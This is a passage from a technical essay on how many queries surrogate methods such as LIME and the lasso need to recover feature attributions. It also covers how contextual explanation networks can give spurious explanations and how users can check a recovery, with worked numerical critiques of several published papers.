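Karakaya and Ercetin also argue that recovery becomes reliable whenever R is below C. Their maximum-likelihood decoder fits a least-squares model to every possible set of k features and chooses the set with the smallest error. Finding 5 features out of 100 this way would take 75 million regressions, so they tested it on a small problem.

In each trial, two of 12 features were relevant, with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. The answers had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Karakaya and Ercetin applied three decoders to the same data: maximum likelihood, the lasso (as in LIME), and ordinary least squares on all 12 features (as in KernelSHAP). For the lasso and least squares, they selected the two features with the largest coefficients. As the number of queries grew, maximum likelihood went sharply from failure to success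 near their information benchmark. The lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most.

The benchmark is the number of queries at which the estimated information about Φ exceeds the entropy of the choice of features, here log₂ 66 = 6.04 bits for the 66 possible pairs. But Φ contains the sizes of the coefficients as well as their positions. If each mask keeps a feature with probability ½ and the user already knows which two features matter, three queries give 5.84 bits about the sizes alone, and four give more than 6.04. Four queries would therefore meet the benchmark even if they gave no information about which features matter.

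Four queries are also too few to identify the features reliably. Four masks give only 16 patterns of keeping and replacing a feature, so two of the 12 features often share a pattern, and no decoder can tell them apart. Even a perfect decoder would find the right pair at most 55% of the time. Passing the benchmark is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reliable recovery.

The information estimate makes the benchmark even more lenient. It uses a finite number of simulated explanations to approximate the logarithm of an average probability. This makes the estimate too high on average, so it can cross the threshold too early.

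Karakaya and Ercetin call the distance between the lasso and maximum-likelihood curves an algorithmic gap, a range in which recovery is possible but the lasso, the usual method, fails. The experiment supports this directly, regardless of the benchmark, because the maximum-likelihood decoder succeeded on the same data.

### Why there is no single sharp boundary

The claim that recovery is reliable below capacity has a more basic problem. With normally distributed coefficients, the mask that keeps every feature gives the most information about Φ. In the experiment above, querying with this mask returns the sum of the two coefficients plus noise, which gives 3.83 bits about Φ but none about which features matter. Repeating the query a million times would determine the sum very precisely without ruling out any pair of features.

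Repeated queries also add less and less information about a fixed explanation. For one coefficient from a standard normal distribution and noise with standard deviation 0.1, T queries that keep its feature give ½ log₂(1 + 100T) bits. This is 3.3 bits after one query and 5.0 after ten, far below ten times the first query's information. T × C is still an upper limit for masks fixed in advance, but the user can learn much less than that, so a rate below C doesn't guarantee recovery.

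The published proof of reliable recovery bounds the chance that each wrong set of features fits better than the true set, then adds up these chances. According to the proof, the total vanishes exactly when R is below C. But the wrong sets that are hardest to exclude usually differ from the true set in one feature, and how well the queries can exclude them depends on that feature's coefficient.

Sparse regression researchers had already identified this problem. In *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery*, Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran (2008) describe the search for relevant features as a channel-coding problem and note that the simple capacity bound is loose when more than one feature matters. One reason is that the bound uses total signal strength, which can be large even if one coefficient is tiny.

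Suppose the user already knows four of the five relevant features in the earlier example. Finding the last one among the remaining 96 takes 6.6 bits of information. If all five coefficients are equal, each contributes about 2 to the signal-to-noise ratio of 10. If the last coefficient is a tenth as large, it contributes 0.02, and each query gives at most 0.014 bits about its position. The user then needs at least 460 queries to find it, compared with a minimum of 16 to find all five when their coefficients are equal.

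This also affects the experiment with 12 features. In 15% of the trials, at least one of the two normally distributed coefficients would be smaller in absolute value than the noise standard deviation of 0.1. Finding a feature with a coefficient of 0.1 takes at least 22 queries, even if the user already knows the other feature.

Wainwright (2007), in *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting*, makes the smallest coefficient β part of the result. For normally distributed queries and noise of variance 1, a constant times the larger of

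k log(d/k) and log(d − k)/β²

is enough queries for the best decoder, provided that β² times the number of queries also grows without limit. No decoder can succeed with fewer than a constant times log(d/k)/β². When k is much smaller than d and β² is of order 1/k, both results are typically of order k log d.

Jin and colleagues found the exact constant for a fixed number of relevant features. As d grows, the user needs log₂ d/c(w) queries, where w contains the non-zero coefficients and

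c(w) = the minimum over subsets J of (1/(2|J|)) log₂(1 + (s²/σ²) Σ_{j in J} w_j²).

Here s² is the average square of the query entries, σ² is the noise variance, and |J| is the number of features in the subset. The minimum occurs at the subset that is hardest to identify. With s = 1 and σ = 0.1, coefficients of 1 and 1 give c(w) = 1.91, while coefficients of 1 and 0.1 give 0.5. For a million features, the formula gives about 10 queries for the equal coefficients and 40 for the unequal ones.

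A sharp boundary therefore exists when the coefficients are fixed, but its position depends on their values. If the coefficients are random, as in Karakaya and Ercetin's experiment, each draw has its own boundary. Jin and colleagues compare this to a radio link whose signal strength is random but stays constant during a transmission. For bounded random coefficients, they show that the remaining error probability is at most the probability of drawing coefficients too weak for the number of queries.

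In Wainwright's analysis, the lasso needs about 2k ln(d − k) queries to find k features out of d, or about 46 queries for 5 features out of 100. The formula is for large problems, so 46 is only a rough guide. When k is small relative to d and β² is of order 1/k, the lasso needs the same order of queries as the best possible decoder. When k is a fixed fraction of d, a number of queries proportional to d can be enough for the best decoder but not for the lasso.

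### Curvature is not random noise

A linear surrogate can't fit a model with interactions exactly. Karakaya and Ercetin model this misfit as Gaussian noise, which they call the worst case for capacity. Gaussian noise does give the lowest capacity for a given signal and noise variance, so the true capacity could be higher. Insufficient capacity under Gaussian noise therefore doesn't prove that recovery is impossible for a deterministic model. That proof would need an upper limit on capacity.

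They tested misfit with fewer queries than features and coefficients of 1 or −1. The answers were

Y = zᵀΦ + α zᵀQz + noise,

where z is the mask, Q is a fixed matrix of interactions and α sets their strength. With noise but no interactions, both ridge regression and the lasso went from almost certain failure to almost certain success as the noise fell, and the lasso succeeded at higher noise levels. With interactions but no noise, both methods had an error floor once the interactions became about as strong as the linear part. Their error probability then no longer approached zero.

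This shows that a linear fit fails, but a different method could still succeed on the same answers. If the user knows Q, they can subtract αzᵀQz and recover zᵀΦ exactly. If Q is unknown, they can include the interactions in the surrogate. For two features, suppose the masks (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give answers of 1, 0 and 1.5, with a baseline of 0. The coefficients are then 1 and 0, and the interaction is 0.5. With 12 features, the surrogate has 79 unknowns (an intercept, 12 coefficients and 66 pairwise interactions), which 79 suitable masks determine exactly.

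However many masks the user submits, the answers can't separate the linear coefficient Φ_j from the diagonal entry Q_jj. A mask contains only zeros and ones, so z_j² = z_j, and Q_jj has the same effect as a change in the coefficient on feature j. The answers therefore determine only the sum Φ_j + αQ_jj. If Q has a non-zero diagonal, the linear part of the formula isn't identifiable, even though the total effect of each feature is.

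### How finely should a user divide an image?

Karakaya and Ercetin also use the converse to explain why dividing an image into more segments can make its explanation worse. If k of the d segments are relevant, the entropy is log₂ of the number of ways to choose k from d. It rises with d, while T queries supply at most TC bits. They define the critical resolution as the largest d for which the entropy is at most TC, and conclude that no method can recover the explanation when d is larger.

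One test used a photograph of an astronaut and a model that added up pixel intensities in a rectangle around the face, with Gaussian noise. With 300 queries and ridge regression, the explanation matched the face well when there were few segments. The match worsened as the number of segments rose from about 150 to 300, then collapsed. In a demonstration with 800 queries, an explanation using about 60 segments located the face, but one using about 10,000 separate pixels did not.

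These failures are probably due more to the regression than to a shortage of information. At 1.73 bits per query, 300 queries supply 519 bits. Choosing 5 of 300 segments takes only 34 bits, or at least 20 queries. If the face covers 5% of the image, or 15 segments, the choice takes 83 bits, or at least 48 queries. Ridge regression fails near 300 segments because it must then estimate about as many coefficients as it has answers.

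At the level of pixels, the conclusion depends on what the user already knows. Identifying an arbitrary set of 500 pixels out of 10,000 takes about 2,860 bits, while 800 queries at the same rate supply 1,384. But the relevant region in the experiment was a rectangle, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 25.5 million rectangles. A user who knows that the region is a rectangle therefore needs only 24.6 bits, or at least 15 queries. Merging pixels into segments is one way to use such knowledge.

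In another test, Karakaya and Ercetin used the lasso and compared its accuracy with their estimate of the available information. The lasso's match with the face stayed high until the entropy exceeded this estimate, then fell sharply. This agrees with their theory, but a larger d also makes the lasso's task harder, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. They suggest that splitting text into more tokens could cause a similar problem, but haven't tested this.

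### Surrogates for language models

The same calculations help to judge methods that explain language models from few masked queries. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces which earlier sentences in a conversation influenced a model's output. One version fits a lasso surrogate to 64 masked queries, each of which keeps each sentence with probability ½. The median conversation in one of the test data sets has 77 sentences, so the surrogate has more coefficients to estimate than queries to estimate them from.

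If five sentences matter, identifying them takes 24.2 bits, or at least 15 queries at 1.73 bits each. Wainwright's formula for the lasso gives about 43 queries for five relevant sentences, 60 for seven and 68 for eight, so 64 queries could be enough for up to seven if the effects are strong and nearly additive. If many sentences have small effects, the lasso will still return a short list, but the list will depend on the penalty as much as on the model.

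Other methods look for interactions instead of treating them as noise. Suppose a prompt contains the same fact in two sentences and the model answers correctly if either is present. Its output is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, where the last term is an interaction that arises because the sentences are redundant. *SPEX* (2025) finds interactions by choosing masks in structured groups. Within a group, the coefficients of different interactions combine into sums, and a sparse Fourier transform uses these sums to identify the few important interactions. It needs about 20,000 queries to find interactions of up to five features in an input with 100 features.

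*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold by using the fact that when a group of features interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. For the strongest interactions in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, on average more than 80% of the subgroups with one feature fewer were also among the strongest. The method fits gradient-boosted decision trees to the model's answers and then reads the interactions from the trees. Such trees build interactions up one feature at a time.

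This helps because it reduces the number of bits needed to identify a group of features. Choosing a group of five from 100 features takes 26.2 bits, but if the user already knows four of its members, only 96 candidates remain for the fifth, and choosing among them takes 6.6 bits. In the experiments, about 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' accuracy. Butler and colleagues report that their surrogates reproduced the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than lasso surrogates without interactions, whose accuracy levelled off as the number of queries grew.

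Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. That would be more than enough to fit every coefficient of an ordinary linear surrogate. They measured accuracy on new masks because the true interactions in a language model aren't known.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) remove the dependence on the number of tokens, but for a different quantity and with more access to the model. They estimate how removing each token on its own would change the output. Up to a constant factor, their method needs √(log(1/ε))/ε calls for an error of order ε, or one call per token if that is fewer. They also prove that no method with the same access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

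One method lets each token fade out gradually, so that the output becomes a smooth function with a Taylor series. Backpropagation gives the linear term for every token in one call. The method estimates the higher-order terms from derivatives in random directions and directly tests the tokens whose estimates are least certain. Its guarantee requires the higher-order terms to shrink fast enough, a condition called stability. Liaw and colleagues found evidence of stability in a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, but it can depend on how the tokens fade out.

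This result doesn't contradict the limits on masked queries, because one call returns a gradient with an entry for every token, not a single number. The scores also differ from a surrogate's coefficients. For the prompt that states a fact twice, removing either sentence alone changes nothing, so both score zero. A linear surrogate fitted to all four masks with equal weight gives each sentence a coefficient of ½.

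Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) drop the assumption that the model has a sparse linear explanation. They look for the surrogate with at most k non-zero coefficients that best fits the model's predictions near the explained point, and require it to match the prediction at that point exactly. If the search is exact, a number of queries polynomial in k, 1/ε and log d is enough to come within ε of the smallest possible error.

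They also bound a second error, which measures how far the model's predictions differ from the explained prediction among inputs with the same surrogate score as the explained input. This error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fitting error, where σ here sets how closely the samples cluster around the explained point. For k = 5, the factor is 32 with uniform samples (σ = 0) and 1.27 with σ = 3. A faster approximate search also has a guarantee, but the number of queries it needs grows roughly as e^(2σ). In experiments, both searches had a lower second error than LIME, although LIME sometimes fitted the sampled predictions better because it didn't have to match the explained prediction.

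A nearly optimal fit may not identify the features that matter. For the prompt with the repeated fact, a surrogate limited to one sentence fits equally well with either of the two sentences that state the fact, so more queries would not help to choose between them.

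## Do accurate predictions show that the coefficients were used?

A surrogate can recover a contextual explanation network's coefficients exactly even if the features had no influence on the network's decision. This can happen when the context alone is enough to predict the answer. The encoder then determines the class from the context and outputs the same coefficients for every input it assigns to that class.

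### One set of coefficients per class

Suppose a bank trains such a network on scanned application files, and every scan carries a stamp that records the loan officer's decision. The encoder learns to detect the stamp and outputs weights on income and debt of (1, 1) for approvals and (−1, −1) for refusals. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 gets log-odds of 5 or −5, depending on the stamp, so the predicted probability of approval is 99.3% or 0.7%. Income and debt are never negative, so no applicant's figures can reverse the prediction set by the stamp.

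An analyst who keeps the scan fixed and varies income and debt recovers (1, 1) without error. These are the weights the network applies, and raising debt raises its log-odds. But the bank would be wrong to tell the applicant that debt helped secure the loan. Al-Shedivat and colleagues call such explanations spurious.

They describe two situations that make the problem more likely. In one, the context predicts the label well and already contains the information in the features. Their study of survival in intensive care is an extreme case because it used the same 50 variables as both context and features. In the other, the features predict the label poorly even within a given context. Changing the training objective can help only in the first situation, because in the second the features contain little information about the label.

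### A toy data set with two solutions

Al-Shedivat and colleagues illustrate the collapse with a made-up data set in three dimensions. The vertical axis is the context, and the two horizontal axes are the features. No plane separates the two classes, but the context alone is enough to tell them apart. The network learns to select one coefficient vector for each context from a dictionary of two. Ordinary training produced two planes, and the network used each one only for points of a single class. When the researchers added a term that rewards uncertainty about the class given the coefficients to the training objective, each plane separated the two classes within the contexts for which it was selected.

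Four cases with one feature x are enough to reproduce this. The table gives each network's weight on x, its intercept and the resulting log-odds of class 1.

| Context | x | Class | Collapsed network: weight, intercept | Log-odds | Other network: weight, intercept | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1, −5 | −6 | 5, 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1, 5 | 4 | 5, 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1, −5 | −4 | −5, 0 | −5 |
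| 4 | −1 | 1 | −1, 5 | 6 | −5, 0 | 5 |

Both networks classify all four cases correctly. In the collapsed network, the intercept determines the class, and the weight on x is an incidental result of training. The other network applies the same coefficients to one case of each class, so it has to use x to tell them apart.

This differs from the ambiguity in self-explaining networks, where different coefficients give the same predictions for every possible input. Here, accuracy on the original data doesn't distinguish the two networks, but their predictions differ for inputs outside that data. If x changes to −1 in context 2, the collapsed network still predicts class 1, while the other network switches to class 0. A surrogate fitted using such queries recovers either network's coefficients.

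### Estimating the entropy from a minibatch

The conditional entropy H(Y | θ) is the average uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the coefficients θ are known. It is zero for the labels in the collapsed network and one bit in the other. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore train the network to predict accurately while keeping H(Y | θ) high. They estimate it from each minibatch, the small group of cases that the training procedure handles at one time:

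1. Compute the coefficients φ(c_i) for case i.
2. Apply them to the features of every case in the batch, and average the predicted probabilities of each class.
3. Take minus the logarithm of each average, weight it by the probability that the network gives that class for case i, and add up the results.
4. Average over all cases i.

For a batch of B cases, the estimate is

(1/B) Σ_i Σ_y −P(y | x_i, φ(c_i)) log₂[ (1/B) Σ_j P(y | x_j, φ(c_i)) ].

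The published formula omits the minus sign. With the four toy cases as the batch, the estimate is 0.08 bits for the collapsed network and 1 bit for the other.

This estimate is biased, although Al-Shedivat and colleagues call it unbiased. If the features are independent of the context, it is too low on average, because the entropy of an average over a few cases tends to be lower than the entropy of the average over all cases. For the second toy network, random batches of two would give 0.53 bits on average instead of 1. In half of these batches, both cases have the same x, so the coefficients seem to determine the class.

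Dependence between features and context has the opposite effect and raises the entropy estimate. The second step combines each context's coefficients with features from the whole batch, including features that never occur in that context. Suppose class 0 always has x = −1 and class 1 always has x = 1, and the encoder outputs a weight of 5 for class 0 and 6 for class 1. The weight determines the class, so the entropy of the label given the weight is zero, but the estimate is 1 bit. In general, the formula approaches a cross-entropy as the batch grows, which is never lower than the entropy it replaces.

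This second error may be useful for training. The network with weights 5 and 6 responds to x and would change its answer if x changed sign, so a high estimate describes its behaviour fairly. The error is a problem only when someone uses the estimate in a theorem about the true entropy.

### What high entropy guarantees

Proposition 4 of Al-Shedivat and colleagues is such a theorem. Suppose the network's accuracy is at least 1 − ε and H(Y | θ) is at least δ bits. Then the features raise accuracy, compared with guessing the label from the coefficients alone, by at least

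(δ − 1)/log₂|𝒴| − ε,

where |𝒴| is the number of classes.

The proof applies Fano's inequality, as in the query bounds, to a guess based only on θ. If the guess is wrong with probability P, then

H₂(P) + P log₂(|𝒴| − 1) ≥ H(Y | θ) ≥ δ.

where H₂(P) is again the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The same simplifications as before, H₂(P) ≤ 1 and log₂(|𝒴| − 1) < log₂|𝒴|, give P ≥ (δ − 1)/log₂|𝒴|. The accuracy of the guess is therefore at most 1 − (δ − 1)/log₂|𝒴|. Subtracting this from 1 − ε gives the proposition.

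With ten classes, δ = 3 and ε = 0.05, a guess from the coefficients alone is wrong at least 2/3.32 = 60% of the time. The network is wrong at most 5% of the time, so the features add at least 55 percentage points of accuracy. Solving Fano's inequality without the two simplifications raises the minimum error of the guess to 65% and the minimum gain to 60 percentage points.

### Two classes

With two classes, log₂|𝒴| is 1 and the entropy of the label cannot exceed 1 bit. The bound is then δ − 1 − ε, which is never positive. The proposition is true but uninformative for the toy data and the poverty study, which both have two classes. In the second toy network, the features raise accuracy from 50% to 100%, but the proposition guarantees only a gain of at least 0.

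The simplification H₂(P) ≤ 1 causes this, because it gives away a whole bit when there is only one bit to begin with. Without it, the repair is short. For two classes log₂(|𝒴| − 1) is zero, so Fano's inequality becomes

H₂(P) ≥ δ.

Let p(δ) be the error rate between 0 and ½ whose entropy is δ. Then P ≥ p(δ), and the features add at least

p(δ) − ε.

When δ = 1, p(δ) is 0.5, which gives the correct gain of 50 percentage points for the second toy network. An entropy of 0.9 bits gives p(δ) = 0.32, and 0.5 bits gives 0.11.

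### The poverty study in Uganda

The network that classified household clusters in Uganda from satellite images and survey answers mostly selected one of two coefficient vectors. Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimate the entropy of the label at about 77% for the vector selected more often in urban areas and 72% for the rural one, which is 0.77 and 0.72 bits because there are two classes. They conclude that high accuracy and high entropy together make them "confident in the produced explanations".

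The binary bound supports a much weaker conclusion. With an entropy of 0.77 bits, a guess from the coefficients alone is wrong at least 22.5% of the time, and with 0.72 bits, at least 19.9%. The overall minimum is between these figures and depends on how often the network selected each vector. The network's own error rate was 18.5%, so the features add at least 1.4 to 4.0 percentage points of accuracy.

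If the entropies are exact and the network always selects one of the two vectors, these are exactly the error rates of the best possible guess. A rule that uses only the encoder's selected vector, without the survey answers, would then be right 77.5% to 80.1% of the time. Logistic regression on the 65 survey variables reached 75.7% accuracy, and an ordinary neural network with both the survey answers and the image data reached 77.4%.

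A rule this crude could do so well for two reasons. If about four in five clusters belong to the same class, always guessing that class would do as well, and the choice of vector may carry no information about the class. Otherwise, the encoder tends to select one vector for poor clusters and the other for the rest, which would be a partial collapse. The class balance would show which explanation is right.

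The guaranteed gain is also fragile, because it disappears if the true entropy is below 0.69 bits (equivalent to an error rate of 18.5%), and the estimate for the rural vector is only 0.03 bits above that. Two likely errors make the estimates too high. First, if the estimates come from the minibatch formula, they combine each vector with survey answers from the whole country, although urban and rural households answer differently. Second, the encoder outputs a weighted average of dictionary entries, which may be close to one entry without being equal to it, and treating all such averages as the same vector discards information. For example, if the encoder used slightly different averages for poor clusters and for the others, the exact coefficients could reveal the label even if the choice of vector did not.

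The sample is small too. Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe a test set of 142 clusters, on which an accuracy of 81.5% has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. According to an appendix, the results come from five-fold cross-validation. Even if the cross-validation covers all 642 clusters, the standard error is about 1.5 points, as large as the smaller of the two gains.

### Contribution and recovery are separate

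Both bounds concern how much the features add to accuracy, and neither limits the distance between the recovered coefficients θ̂ and the network's coefficients θ*. In the bank with stamped files, the features add nothing to accuracy, yet the surrogate recovers (1, 1) exactly. In the second toy network, the features add 50 points, but a user who queries context 2 only at x = 1 cannot tell the weight of 5 from an intercept of 5.

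A contribution of zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the features, either. The network with weights 5 and 6 multiplies x by its weight in every prediction, but the weight alone is enough to identify the class. The features and the coefficients carry the same information in this network, so adding one to the other provides nothing new.

### Later contextualised models

*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024) applies the same design to medical decisions. One of its models predicts whether doctors will prescribe antibiotics to intensive-care patients. The context is the patient's history, including earlier prescriptions, and the features are seven current measurements such as temperature and white blood cell count. A lasso penalty shrinks the coefficients, but the training objective has no term for conditional entropy.

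After each patient's first time step, the coefficient vectors form two clusters. In one, 99.8% of the vectors belong to patients who had just received antibiotics, and in the other, 99.3% belong to patients who had not. Patients usually stay on or off antibiotics from one time step to the next, so the coefficients alone should predict the next prescription fairly well. The model scored 0.82 on ranking accuracy, where chance gives 0.5, compared with 0.57 for a single logistic regression and 0.83 for an unrestricted recurrent network.

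Deuschel and colleagues interpret the clusters as evidence that doctors weigh symptoms differently after a prescription. They may be right, and their method converged to the true weights in a simulation where those were known. But the same clusters would appear if the encoder mainly passed on the previous prescription. Their second version, which scores 0.79 to 0.80, adds a separate term for the history to the log-odds. This term can show the influence of the previous prescription explicitly, but nothing in the formula stops the encoder from also putting that information into the weights.

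Yao and colleagues discuss a related failure, spurious adaptation, in which a model adapts to a context feature whose link to the label no longer holds in a new environment. They recommend training on varied environments or adding a constraint that favours stable relationships. Neither would necessarily prevent the collapse, because a context can predict the label reliably in every environment and still make the features redundant.

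The design has also become more general. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "neural generation and interpretable execution", in which a neural network generates a simple model that then makes the prediction. The paper argues that a user can understand one step of a computation without tracing the steps before it, and informally calls a system interpretable if the user can forecast its outputs. A collapsed network meets this standard. Anyone shown the weights (1, 1) can forecast an approval, but the real decision was the choice of those weights, which the paper says the user need not trace.

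### The same collapse in neighbouring methods

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) studies the problem more directly, in methods that explain a prediction by selecting a few features and that train the selector and predictor together. The selector can predict the class and encode it in its choice of feature, for example by selecting income for approvals and debt for refusals. The predictor can then recover the class from which feature was selected, without using the feature's value. If there are at least as many features as classes and the labels contain no noise, one selected feature is enough to encode the class. A penalty on the number of selected features favours this encoding, so demanding short explanations can make the problem worse.

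*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage as absent only if, given the values of the selected features, learning that the selector chose them does not change the probabilities of the labels. This standard would be too strict for a contextual explanation network, whose coefficients are supposed to carry information from the context. If rural areas are poorer, the output of an encoder that distinguishes them from urban areas will contain information about poverty. Maximising the entropy without limit would penalise that legitimate information too.

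A similar issue arises in concept-based models, which first predict concepts that people can name, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predict the label from them. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes a version in which a network generates new weights on the concept scores for each input, much as a context encoder does. These weights depend on detailed numerical representations of the concepts, so they too could encode the label.

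There is evidence that such representations carry this information in concept embedding models, a related design. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), removing up to 90% of the annotated concepts from a data set of bird photographs left the models' accuracy essentially unchanged. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that closing off these routes by forcing all information through the named concepts can substantially reduce accuracy when the concepts don't contain enough information about the label.

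*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) measures leakage as a difference between two entropies: the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts, minus the uncertainty that remains after adding the model's estimates of them. The same idea gives a more direct measure of what the features contribute in a contextual explanation network,

I(Y; X | θ) = H(Y | θ) − H(Y | X, θ),

which is the information that the features X add once the coefficients are known. High H(Y | θ) alone doesn't make this large, because the features may leave the label just as uncertain. With two classes, H(Y | X, θ) is at most the entropy of the network's error rate. For the Uganda study that is 0.69 bits, so if the published entropies are right, the survey answers add at least 0.03 to 0.08 bits.

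## How can a user check that a recovery succeeded?

A surrogate can match a model's predictions almost perfectly without recovering the feature attributions. Al-Shedivat and colleagues showed this by fitting LIME to features they had corrupted with noise.

### A good fit to noise

Two networks were trained on each of two data sets, images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and film reviews (IMDB). One was an ordinary neural network that read only the context, which was the whole image or review. The other was a contextual explanation network, which read the context and also applied coefficients to interpretable features. For the digits, these features were the pixels of a smaller copy of the image or a standard description of its edges. For the reviews, they were the words or the topics.

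They then added more and more Gaussian noise to the features, or dropped some at random, and left the context intact. LIME kept matching the ordinary network's decisions almost perfectly, while the contextual network's error rate rose. With clean features, the two kinds of network had read digits about equally well. Al-Shedivat and colleagues' companion paper gives error rates of 0.75% for the ordinary network and 0.73% or 0.76% for the contextual one, depending on the features.

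The ordinary network did not take the interpretable features as input, so it had no coefficients for LIME to recover. If a user changed those features and kept the image the same, the network's prediction would not change. LIME could still fit the predictions, because a linear model with enough features can fit any set of predictions. Suppose two applications have log-odds of 2 and −1, and their features are random numbers, (0.3, −1.2) for the first and (1.1, 0.4) for the second. Weights of about −0.28 and −1.74 reproduce both predictions. If the first application's features are replaced with new random numbers, (−0.5, 0.8), the surrogate predicts −1.25, but the model still returns 2. LIME also fits a new surrogate for every input, and an intercept alone is enough to match a single prediction.

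A user can test whether the features in a contextual network carry a meaningful signal by changing them while holding the context fixed. This test is more direct than checking accuracy, and it works whether or not the network has collapsed, meaning that its intercept already determines the class. Al-Shedivat and colleagues conclude that high accuracy would indicate a meaningful signal in the features. That may usually be true, but a collapsed network would stay accurate however noisy the features became.

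### Checks that need only predictions

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error on fresh samples | Overfitting, and curvature or jumps in the neighbourhood | Features tied together in all samples; contexts that move with the features |
| Smallest eigenvalue of M | Directions that the samples barely cover | Anything about the model |
| Repeated runs | Too few samples | Errors that recur in every run |
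| Halving the radius | Curvature and jumps | Errors that do not depend on the radius |
| Confidence intervals | Too few samples, and how many more to draw | Errors that recur in every run |

Testing on fresh samples would have exposed the fit to random numbers, but it does little to show which target a surrogate has found. The model that multiplies x by a weight of x² uses a weight of 1 at x = 1. A surrogate fitted within 0.1 of that point has a slope of 3.006, yet its R² is 0.997 on both the original samples and fresh ones.

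A user can compute the smallest eigenvalue before making any queries, but it depends on the units of the features. If debt is recorded in dollars and income in tens of thousands of dollars, the eigenvalue reflects the choice of units more than the variety of the applicants, so the user should put the features on a common scale before computing it.

Repeating the procedure with new random samples measures only sampling error, so consistent results can still be wrong. A procedure that ignores the model and always returns (100, 100) gives the same result every time. In the file of applications where incomes rise with the urban share, every large sample gives an income weight of about 0.95 instead of 0.7. LIME with a bandwidth of 0.1 gave one wine a coefficient of zero for every feature, and would presumably do so again on the next run.

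Halving the radius is more useful if the target is the gradient. For x³ at x = 1, radii of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 give slopes of 3.6, 3.15 and 3.04. The change shrinks by a factor of four at each step, which is expected when the error is proportional to the square of the radius. The user can cancel most of that error by combining two of the slopes: (4 × 3.15 − 3.6)/3 = 3, which is the gradient. No radius brings the slope to the coefficient in use, which is 1, because the gap between that coefficient and the gradient stays the same. If the slope doubles each time the radius halves, the explained point probably lies on a jump. If the predictions are rounded, the slopes become erratic at very small radii.

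Where the model should be exactly linear, as a contextual network is at a fixed context, OpenAPI's consistency test is a stricter check.

### How many samples make the coefficients stable?

S-LIME, introduced in *Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021), uses a hypothesis test based on the central limit theorem to decide how many samples to draw. (It is unrelated to the s-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues, which changes how the samples are drawn.) Suppose two features have coefficients of 0.30 and 0.20 after 100 samples, and the difference has a standard error of 0.08. That is too uncertain to say which feature ranks first. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so if the estimates stayed the same, the difference would become significant at the 5% level after about 100 × (1.96 × 0.08/0.10)² = 246 samples.

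In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) give each coefficient a credible interval, a range that contains it with a stated probability if the statistical model is right. Their method, BayesLIME, centres each interval on LIME's usual coefficient and treats the surrogate's misfit as Gaussian noise, with less noise for samples closer to the explained point. For one defendant in the COMPAS data on reoffending, the intervals overlapped after 100 perturbations, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. After 2,000 perturbations, the intervals had separated and "Female" ranked first.

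The method also estimates how many more queries the user needs. For masks that keep each feature with probability ½, the total is

N = 4s²z² / (π̄W²),

where s² is the weighted mean squared error of a first, small fit, π̄ is the average distance weight, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The 4 appears because a mask entry that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has a variance of ¼. Slack and colleagues define W as the full width of the interval, but their derivation sets W equal to z standard deviations, which is half the width. The difference is a factor of four in the number of queries. With s² = 0.01, π̄ = 0.5 and a target width of 0.04, the formula as published asks for 192 queries, which would give an interval 0.08 wide. The correct total is 768.

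Slack and colleagues also propose querying the points where the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain, which made the procedure up to twice as fast. But this changes the sampling distribution, so if the model is non-linear, the surrogate can converge to different coefficients.

They state that with unlimited perturbations the coefficients converge to the "true feature importance scores". For a non-linear model, these scores can only be the surrogate's own large-sample limit. With 1,000 samples spread evenly from 0 to 2, the usual 95% interval for the slope of x³ runs from about 3.5 to 3.7. This excludes both the gradient, 3, and the weight in use, 1, and more samples would only narrow the interval around 3.6. The interval is also about a fifth too narrow as a measure of sampling error, because the misfit is largest at the ends of the range, where samples influence the slope most. Standard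 errors that allow for uneven noise correct this.

Theorems on LIME's convergence have the same target and are far too cautious to serve as stopping rules. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* proves that the coefficients come within ε of their limit once the number of samples exceeds a constant times

ε⁻² d⁷ e^(4/ν²) log(8d/η),

for d patches, bandwidth ν and failure probability η, if the model's output is at most 1 in size. With ten patches, ν = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, this is about 7 × 10¹⁶, before the constant. The corresponding bound in *GLIME* contains the factor 2^(4d), so each additional feature multiplies it by at least 16.

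### Tests on models with known coefficients

A user can detect bias only by comparing the recovered attributions with a known answer. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) takes this answer from logistic regression and naive Bayes, whose log-odds are a sum of one term per feature. It compares these terms with the attributions of LIME, SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) and LPI, using Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and rank correlation. Working in log-odds avoids the distortion that probabilities introduce.

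Whether a recovery counts as successful can depend on the measure used and on whether the target is the weights or the contributions. For the credit applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, the weights are (0.7, −0.8) and the contributions are (2.8, −0.8). If a method returned the contributions exactly, its output would have a fairly high cosine similarity of 0.84 with the weights. But ranking the features by absolute value puts debt first for the weights and income first for the contributions.

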